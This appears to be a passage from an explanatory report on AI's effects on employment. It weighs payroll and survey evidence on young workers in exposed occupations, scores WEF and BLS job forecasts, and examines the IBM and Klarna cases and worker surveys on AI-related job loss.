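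The general slowdown in hiring may be part of the answer, because it hurts those who don't yet have a job. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite LinkedIn figures from July 2025 showing entry-level hiring 23% below its pre-pandemic rate, not much worse than the 18% fall in all hiring. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, has argued similarly, according to Fortune (2026). But a general slowdown doesn't by itself explain why young people fared differently in more and less exposed occupations.

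### What was visible by the end of 2024

The gap was already large in 2024. Comparing that year's average with the average for 2022, employment growth at ages 22 to 25 was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. By mid-2026 the difference had reached about 20.5 points, so nearly two-thirds of it had appeared within about two years of ChatGPT's release. (These figures compare the two extreme fifths, so they differ from the 19% gap, which compares the top two with the other three.)

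It's harder to believe that AI caused the earliest part of the decline. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that almost half of the decline that the 2025 version found for software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 6% of businesses with 250 or more employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, and fewer than 10% said they planned to within six months.

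Suppose those 6% of businesses employed 6% of young workers in exposed occupations and stopped hiring them entirely for a year. A quarter of these workers would age out of the group, which lowers its total employment by very little:

0.06 × 0.25 = 0.015, or 1.5%

If a third of the remaining workers also quit and nobody replaced them, the fall would still be only 3%. This isn't a strict limit. The Census question left out many uses of AI, and some managers may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do later. But the calculation makes a large effect by mid-2023 unlikely.

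The payroll researchers have conceded part of this point. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, February 2026) describes a stricter test that compares young workers more and less exposed to AI within the same firm in the same month. If a bank freezes all hiring, for example, the freeze affects both groups, so it doesn't show up as a difference between them. On this test, the decline became notable only in 2024, and the researchers attribute the earlier losses at least partly to other causes.

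That timing fits AI better, since by then businesses had more capable tools and more experience with them. But this test has become less dependable. After the researchers improved their data for the August 2026 version, the within-firm estimates still pointed to a decline, but their precision depended on which firms were included. The raw gap changed much less.

### Divergence before ChatGPT

Employment of young people in exposed occupations had already begun to fall behind two years before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked employment back to 2018 using a smaller set of firms. During the pandemic, office work continued while restaurants and shops closed, so employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed fifth by mid-2020. It then lost about 30 points by June 2026. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed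 the pandemic gain, and by November 2022 the gap between the two groups was roughly what it had been in 2018 and 2019.

Exposed occupations kept declining for more than three years after the end of 2022 and fell another 17 points. The researchers argue that the decline should have stopped at the end of 2022 if these occupations were only returning to normal after an unusual boom.

However, the decline didn't speed up after ChatGPT's release. The first 13 points took about 29 months (0.45 points a month), and the next 17 took 43 months (0.40 points a month). If the fall before November 2022 was a rebound from the pandemic, the later fall needs a new cause, and AI is an obvious candidate. But if some longer-lasting change was already reducing demand for these workers, it could explain the later fall too.

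### Testing the rival explanations

To test for other causes, the researchers adjusted the comparison for features of each occupation. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026. One column uses firms that ADP's records have covered continuously since 2018, and the other uses firms covered continuously since 2021.

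| Adjusted for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Postings that offer remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote-work postings together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Allowing for interest rates makes almost no difference. The occupations most sensitive to rates, by the researchers' measure, were ones like construction, which AI can hardly do. This seems to contradict Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found exposed jobs clustered in finance, technology and professional services, but the measure has weaknesses. It is based on rate changes before 2020, mainly reflects goods-producing industries, and doesn't separate young workers from older ones, so it may miss how the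 2022 rate rises affected a junior analyst at a technology firm. The stronger argument against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening after the Federal Reserve began cutting them.

Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap in one set of firms and reduces it by more than two-thirds in the other. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. But AI may be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

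With that adjustment, the estimate for firms since 2018 has a 95% range of roughly −19 to +1 points, which includes both the full original gap and no gap. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young people also fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, so problems specific to graduates can't explain the whole pattern.

Remote work could hurt beginners because they learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll records and still found a link. They attribute the different results mainly to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings. The link also appears among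 jobs that people can't do from home, the more exposed of which include bank teller and receptionist.

The technology slump does not explain the result either. Leaving out all computer occupations hardly changed the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduced it only slightly. These checks also make it less likely that the cause was a 2022 tax change that stopped American companies from deducting software development costs immediately.

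The best positive evidence that AI slowed employment growth for young workers comes from how people use it. The researchers used data on conversations with Claude to measure, for each occupation, how often people had it do a task for them and how often they worked on the task with it. Having Claude do tasks one standard deviation more often was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25, 4 points lower at 26 to 30 and less than 1 point lower over 50. Working with Claude showed no such link for young workers and a small positive one for workers over 40. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. But the tasks people hand over to Claude are probably also easy to send abroad or give to older software, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

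### A weaker pattern in a national survey

The ADP sample includes few firms with under 10 employees and over-represents manufacturers and occupations exposed to AI. Keeping only firms that lasted the whole period also skews the sample towards successful ones. Employment at these firms grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for national payrolls.

The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment growth at ages 22 to 25 was 2.2 points lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, compared with 13.2 points lower in the ADP records. The survey's 95% range is −5.5 to +1.1 points, so sampling error can't explain the difference between the two sources.

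In white-collar industries (professional services, information and finance), the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 points in the ADP records and 21 points in the survey. The sources differ most for education, health care and public administration, where young people in exposed occupations did worse than others at ADP's clients but much better than others in the national survey.

Part of this disagreement may come from the weights used to turn survey responses into national totals, which changed when the Census Bureau revised how it estimates immigration for 2024. Without the weights, the overall gap rises from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's 13. Young people may also have found work at firms outside the ADP sample, such as new businesses. ADP's figure therefore isn't a reliable estimate for the whole country, though a fall in white-collar industries looks real.

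Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found a similar pattern by age and industry in government employment records, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Those records cover much more of the workforce than ADP's data, but they list workers' industries, not their occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* still calls it premature to claim that AI has harmed particular groups.

### Junior hiring at firms that adopted AI

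If AI caused the decline, firms that use it should have cut junior hiring more than firms that don't. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger tested this with American résumés and job postings in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They identified firms that use AI by looking for generative AI skills in their job postings. They found that fewer people were entering junior roles.

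Their result conflicts with the Danish one, perhaps partly because of how they measured adoption. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job postings reveal who uses a general tool like a chatbot, a problem that also affects Liu and Webber's study. Firms that advertise for AI skills may be doing far more than encouraging people to use ChatGPT, such as building AI into their products or reorganising their staff. The American result could therefore hold for a small group of heavy adopters even if ordinary chatbot use has no effect on hiring.

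ADP removes firms' names from its records, so researchers can't match the records to data on which firms adopted AI. The payroll study compares states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of their workforce, and fell least in states with little use. This is only weak evidence that AI caused the decline, because states with heavy use probably also have more technology companies and more remote work.

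### Why employers' own explanations are hard to use

A count of layoffs that companies blame on AI can overstate or understate AI's effect, even though employers know why they cut a job or left it empty. A company that hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, which would make the count too high. Companies also announce cuts that they later scale back or plan to spread over several years and countries.

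The same count misses jobs that employers never fill. SIEPR reports that personnel executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring. A copywriting agency whose clients have switched to ChatGPT may lay off writers and cite lost contracts as the reason. Other companies may not mention AI because they fear bad publicity.

The payroll records point to reduced hiring, so a low number of layoffs attributed to AI wouldn't contradict them. A better test would be to ask employers how many people they would have hired without AI, though few managers could answer precisely.

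### Exposed occupations and new graduates since 2024

Official figures on occupations show a small decline after 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, as exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers grew with the boom in health care, the decline was 1.6%. That puts the other 17 occupations about 2.4% behind employment as a whole:

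0.984 / 1.008 = 0.976

The 0.2% is the fairer summary of the group, because leaving out medical secretaries, the occupation that grew fastest, makes the result look worse. Their growth also shows that an exposed occupation can grow quickly when demand for its industry is strong.

Studies of new graduates reach different conclusions. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by the subject they studied. For those with degrees most exposed to AI, employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

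Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly household survey to compare recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant rise. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

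Both can be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but isn't unemployed, and an average for all graduates can hide losses among the most exposed. The household survey's small samples also make a modest rise in unemployment hard to detect. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that offer more remote work, so the question of remote work also remains open.

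## Comparing the forecasts and fears with what happened

Most of the forecasts made in 2023 and 2024 run to 2027 or later, so it is too early to judge them fully. The early results are mixed. American employers have added data scientists much faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected, and software developers more slowly. They also employ more claims adjusters than before, although the Bureau expected the number to fall. In a survey of employed Americans in summer 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023.

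### How to score a forecast

Scoring takes five steps:

1. Match the unit. A count of jobs can test a forecast of lost jobs, but not an estimate of tasks that AI could do.
2. Match the place and the period.
3. Check whether the forecast's end date has passed. Until then, the most anyone can do is compare events with the pace it implies.
4. Choose a baseline, such as "nothing changes" or "past growth continues". A forecast is useful only if it comes closer than the baseline.
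5. Name the error. A forecast can have the wrong direction, the wrong size or the wrong timing.

The exposure figures fail at step 1, so later employment counts cannot prove the 300 million, the 40% or the 80% right or wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own exposure ratings in August 2026 and warned in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that a category is "not a forecast of employment growth or decline".

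The Bureau's old projection for photographic process workers shows why it helps to compare a forecast with a baseline. The projection implied about 65,900 workers in 2014, which was 37,100 too high. A baseline that assumed no change since 2004 would have been 57,500 too high. The Bureau underestimated the decline, but its error was about a third smaller than the baseline's.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recalls two earlier forecasts that went wrong. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. His timing was wrong, though AI has come much closer to that since 1985. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become common in medical imaging, and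 the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 products cleared for use. But demand for radiologists rose, and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. Hinton gave no figure for jobs, but his advice was wrong if read as a forecast that demand would fall.

### The forecast that ended in 2025

In 2020 the World Economic Forum estimated that a new division of labour between people and machines would displace 85 million jobs and create 97 million by 2025, across 15 industries in 26 economies. That year has passed, but nobody can check either number, because statistical agencies count how many people work in an occupation, not how many jobs disappeared because of machines.

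The forecast net gain of 12 million jobs is no easier to test. American payrolls alone grew by 11.7 million between December 2020 and November 2022, largely because the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Total employment could therefore have risen by 12 million even if the forecast about machines was wrong.

In the survey behind the estimate, companies expected their shrinking roles to fall from 15.4% of staff to 9%, and their growing roles to rise from 7.8% to 13.5%. A researcher could test these forecasts by returning to the same companies and counting the same roles. Later editions of the survey instead asked larger groups of companies about the next five years.

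A rough check is possible for one part of the 2020 forecast, that machines would do 47% of business tasks by 2025. The share had barely risen by the 2023 edition. The 2025 edition changed the question and let employers say that people and technology did a task together. They put 22% of tasks down to technology alone, 47% to people alone and 30% to the two combined. For machines to reach 47%, they would have to get credit for most of the combined work:

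(47 − 22) / 30 = 0.83, or 83%

If the work done jointly by people and machines is split evenly between them, the machines' share is 37%. Employers seem to have been right about the direction of the change but expected it too soon. This is some reason to doubt that machines displaced 85 million jobs by the forecast date, though changes in who does which tasks don't translate directly into job losses.

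### From a net loss to a net gain

The Forum's 2023 forecast runs to 2027. In the meantime, its 2025 edition offers a revision of sorts, covering 2025 to 2030:

| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | 673 million | 1.2 billion |
| Jobs created | 69 million (10%) | 170 million (14%) |
| Jobs lost | 83 million (12%) | 92 million (8%) |
| Net change | −14 million (−2%) | +78 million (+7%) |

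Both gross numbers rose because the base was larger, but the net loss became a net gain because the expected rates of job creation and loss also changed. This doesn't mean employers had changed their minds about AI, since they had attributed most of the net loss in the 2023 edition to the economy.

The 2025 edition gives separate figures for AI and information processing, which employers expected to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. Those losses are about a tenth of the 92 million total, and the net gain of 2 million is less than 0.2% of the workers covered. The two estimates are so close that it is uncertain whether the net change would be a gain or a loss.

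### How the Bureau revised its projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a new ten-year projection every year, so its revisions are easier to follow. Its *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) gives the 2023–33 rates for software developers and claims adjusters, and its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) gives the next set. The bureau released the newest set in August 2026 with *Employment Projections* (2026).

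| Occupation | 2023–33 | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | +36% | +33.5% | +34.6% |
| Computer and information research scientists | +26% | +19.7% | +21.8% |
| Software developers | +17.9% | +15.8% | +10.2% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −4.4% | −5.1% | −5.5% |
| All occupations | +4.0% | +3.1% | +3.5% |

The Bureau has kept the same direction for all four occupations. The only large and continuing revision is for software developers, whose projected growth has fallen by more than two-fifths. Each edition starts from a new base year, however, so the percentages hide changes in the number of workers. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* and Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* give the latest counts:

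| | Employed in 2023 | Employed in 2025 | Older projection for 2033 | Newest projection for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,692,100 | 1,717,800 | 1,995,700 | 1,892,600 |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 345,200 | 376,100 | 330,000 | 355,500 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has so far been right that the number of software developers would grow, but it overestimated how fast. Its forecast of 17.9% growth over ten years works out to about 3.3% over two. The actual increase was 1.5%, no faster than total employment. The Bureau now expects fewer developers in 2035 than it previously expected in 2033.

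AI may partly explain the revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists computing among the fields where the agency concentrated its AI-related changes. But the agency does not say how much of the cut for software developers came from AI, and the slump in technology hiring after 2022 would also lower a projection that starts from past trends.

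The Bureau projected that employment of claims adjusters would fall 4.4% by 2033, but it instead rose 9% in two years. The Bureau still expects a decline at about the same rate, but from a higher starting point, so its new figure for 2035 is above the number employed in 2023. Software that estimates damage from photographs may yet reduce the number of adjusters. The Bureau also notes that natural disasters raise demand for adjusters, and 13% of adjusters work for the federal government, so insurers' use of AI is only one influence on total employment. Two years of data can't show whether a ten-year projection is right, and the Bureau's estimates for individual occupations carry sampling error.

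### What the Bureau's method cannot show

The Bureau recommends focusing on the direction and relative size of its projected changes rather than their precise values. It says its projections show what would happen under certain assumptions, two of which matter for AI.

The Bureau's projection assumes that the economy will be at full employment in the final year, so the total depends mainly on how many people the Bureau expects to be available for work. Employment grew by 10.9% between 2015 and 2025 and is projected to grow by 3.5% over the next decade, but this slowdown isn't a forecast that AI will destroy jobs. The continued growth also isn't evidence that AI won't cause mass unemployment, because the projection assumes full employment.

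The Bureau also assumes that technology will keep advancing at its past pace. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the Bureau would project more output but the same number of jobs. If some industries gained more than others, employment would shift between them, but the Bureau has no data to estimate those differences.

So the projections work best as a baseline. If employment in an exposed occupation falls far below the Bureau's projection while similar occupations stay close to theirs, the cause is something not reflected in past trends, possibly AI.

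### Counting people in AI occupations

Employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum in 2023 expected the number of AI and machine learning specialists to grow by 40% by 2027, or about 7% a year. American statistics don't list that occupation. The closest ones are data scientists, who build models from data, and computer and information research scientists, a much smaller group.

The number of data scientists has grown far faster than 7% a year. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* lists 168,900 in 2022, and Vault's *Data Scientists*, a careers guide that quotes the Department of Labor, lists 202,900 in 2023. The Bureau's projected gain of 82,500 jobs, or 33.5%, implies about 246,000 in 2024, a rise of 46% in two years. The projection made from the 2022 figures was for only 228,200 by 2032, so employment passed that level eight years early.

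The number of research scientists grew more slowly, by about 10%, from 36,600 in 2023 to about 40,100 in 2024. Together, the figures for the two occupations suggest that the Forum predicted the direction of change correctly for the United States but may have underestimated its size. Employers have since raised their forecast to about 80% growth between 2025 and 2030.

This comparison can't yet show whether the forecast was right, because the forecast covered many countries and ends in 2027. The number of data scientists is an imperfect measure of AI jobs. Some data scientists forecast sales or analyse medical trials without building anything an employer would call AI, while many machine learning engineers are counted as software developers. Employers may also have given the title "data scientist" to people they once called statisticians or analysts, which would raise the count without adding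 any jobs.

AI job postings don't measure how many people work as AI specialists, because they count advertisements across many occupations. There were about 659,000 AI postings in 2024, while the number of data scientists rose by about 43,000.

The growth is also small next to the whole labour market. An extra 43,000 data scientists amount to about 0.03% of payroll employment.

### Jobs in power and data centres

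The 2023 forecasts predicted new AI jobs for people who build AI. By 2026, the Bureau expected much of the extra work to come from the buildings, cables and electricity that AI needs.

It projects that companies providing computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting will add 120,400 jobs between 2025 and 2035, a rise of 25.1%. Utilities should grow faster than any other broad sector, at 9.8%, partly because of demand for power from AI, but that is only 58,800 jobs. Makers of batteries, fibre-optic cable and similar equipment should add another 45,500. These three gains total about 225,000 jobs, more than the 174,700 additional software developers. AI is not the only cause of any of the three gains, and batteries, for example, also go into electric cars.

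Construction is harder to judge because the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the industry to gain 410,700 jobs, or 5.0%, but does not estimate how many will involve data centres. The Bureau also projects employment only for 2035, not for the years in between. If contractors hired 200,000 people to build data centres and let them go in 2032, the projection would not show it.

These jobs affect the net number of jobs, but they do little to help the people most exposed to AI. A copywriter who loses work in Chicago is unlikely to become an electrician at a data centre in Texas.

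### What IBM and Klarna did next

Some employers made forecasts about their own staff, which should be easier to check. In May 2023 Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, said the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs such as human resources. About 26,000 people held such jobs, and Krishna said he could see AI and automation replacing 30% of them, or about 7,800, over the five years to 2028.

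Two years later, Krishna said AI had replaced the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources. At a steady pace, the forecast would have meant about 3,100 jobs by then, although his later figure covered only human resources. Krishna also said total employment had risen because IBM had hired more programmers and salespeople. But IBM's annual reports show that its workforce fell 6% in the two years to the end of 2024, from 311,300 to 293,400. Krishna may have meant a later period or a narrower group of staff.

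A rise or fall in IBM's total headcount can't show whether the forecast was right, because the total also changes when IBM buys or sells a business, moves work between countries or cuts staff for reasons other than AI. Testing the 7,800 figure would require IBM to publish the number of back-office staff each year and the amount of work they handled.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents after one month. Klarna's own workforce fell 38%, from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to the prospectus for its share sale. Most of its customer service agents worked for outside contractors, so the 700 were mostly not part of that headcount and the fall was mostly among other staff, though headlines often put the two figures together.

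Klarna shrank mainly because it stopped hiring in 2023 and did not replace people who left. It credited AI with making this possible. But it had already laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released, as investors lost interest in unprofitable technology companies. Both AI and pressure to cut costs could have reduced the workforce, and it is impossible to tell from the headcount alone how much each contributed.

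In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the focus on cost had lowered the quality of customer service and that the company was recruiting people for it again. Klarna's total workforce kept shrinking, as the company had forecast, and was down to about 2,900 by autumn 2025, although many reports had treated his remarks as proof that replacing staff with AI had failed.

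IBM and Klarna are well known because their chief executives spoke publicly about AI, so they aren't evidence of what employers usually do. Both cases show that checking a company's claim about AI and jobs requires knowing how many people, including contractors, worked in the affected roles before and after the change, and how many of the lost jobs were vacancies left unfilled.

### How many workers say they lost a job to AI

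The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, in *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, asked workers themselves. Dixon commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed American adults between 30 July and 4 August 2026. Three of the questions covered changes since 2023:

| Since 2023, because of AI | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a job | about 3% | 95% |
| Landed a job that did not exist before AI | about 6% | 90% |
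| Received a promotion or advancement | about 9% | 88% |

On each question, another 3–4% were not sure. Dixon, who describes himself as an AI pessimist, was surprised by how few people reported losing a job. Fortune republished the article as *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), under a headline that contrasted the 3% with predictions of job loss.

Three per cent of the sample in Dixon's survey is about 38 people. Applied to the 158 million jobs on American payrolls, that share would be about 4.7 million workers, but this may well be too high. Revell (2026) reports in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* that only 1% of laid-off workers in a Gallup survey gave AI or automation as the reason. American employers lay off or discharge about 20 million people a year, so there were roughly 70 million layoffs and discharges between the start of 2023 and the middle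 of 2026. One per cent of that is 700,000, about a seventh of the estimate from Dixon's survey.

The questions explain part of the difference. Dixon asked directly about AI, while many of Gallup's respondents cited restructuring or the elimination of their role, either of which could have involved AI. Small errors also matter a great deal when few workers have lost a job to AI. If 1% of workers had lost a job to AI and another 2% ticked "yes" by mistake, the survey would show 3%. As Dixon points out, workers often can't know why they lost a job.

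Other features of the survey would make the 3% too low. Nobody in it was jobless, so it missed anyone who lost a job to AI and had not found another. Unemployment was 4.1% at the time. Even if AI had cost one in five unemployed people their job, including them would raise the figure only modestly:

0.959 × 3% + 0.041 × 20% = 3.7%

People who stopped looking for work are also missing. YouGov's respondents volunteered for its online panel, and they may differ from other workers in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

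The difference between the 6% and the 3% does not show that AI created more jobs than it destroyed. Everyone surveyed was employed, so the survey was much more likely to include people who had gained a job than people who had lost one. Someone who lost a job and then found one as an AI data labeller could also answer yes to both questions.

### Why the fear could still be right

Workers expect far more job losses than they report. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. In Dixon's survey, reported job losses were 3% over about three and a half years, or 1.7% every two years, so AI would have to eliminate jobs about 12 times as fast for the 20% average to prove right.

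The average overstates how worried most people were. Among workers who did not use AI at work, 53% put the chance below 5%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 18%. Asking about a particular threat may also raise people's estimates. In a separate 2024 survey by the New York Fed, workers put their chance of losing their job within a year for any reason at 13%. Together, the two results would mean that workers expected AI to cause most job losses, which seems unlikely.

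Hartley and colleagues conclude that the fears "are not borne out", because job postings and layoffs in more exposed occupations showed no statistically significant response to generative AI. That is good evidence against large losses so far. But the researchers first asked all workers the question in March 2026, and the workers' answers can't be scored yet because they look ahead to March 2028.

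Workers also based their fears more on what AI could do than on past layoffs. Each extra ten hours of weekly AI use was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the risk, even among people in the same broad occupation. More fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics or designing technology, while less fearful users were more likely to use it for writing. A programmer who watches AI complete a core part of the job learns something that past employment figures don't include, but it may still be a poor guide to what the employer will do, as the radiologists' case shows.

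Low reported losses are even weaker evidence about jobs that employers never offered. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, 20 of whom leave each year for better jobs. If, because of AI, the firm doesn't replace them for a year, it ends up with 80 analysts, but none of the original 100 has lost a job to AI. The 20 people it would have hired can't report a loss either, and probably don't know the jobs would have existed.

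Klarna shrank largely by hiring fewer people, and payroll records for young workers in occupations exposed to AI also show fewer hires and no rise in departures. Asking recent graduates would help only a little to explain the drop in hiring, because they could say how many applications they had sent and how long they had searched, but not why a company had decided not to advertise a job.
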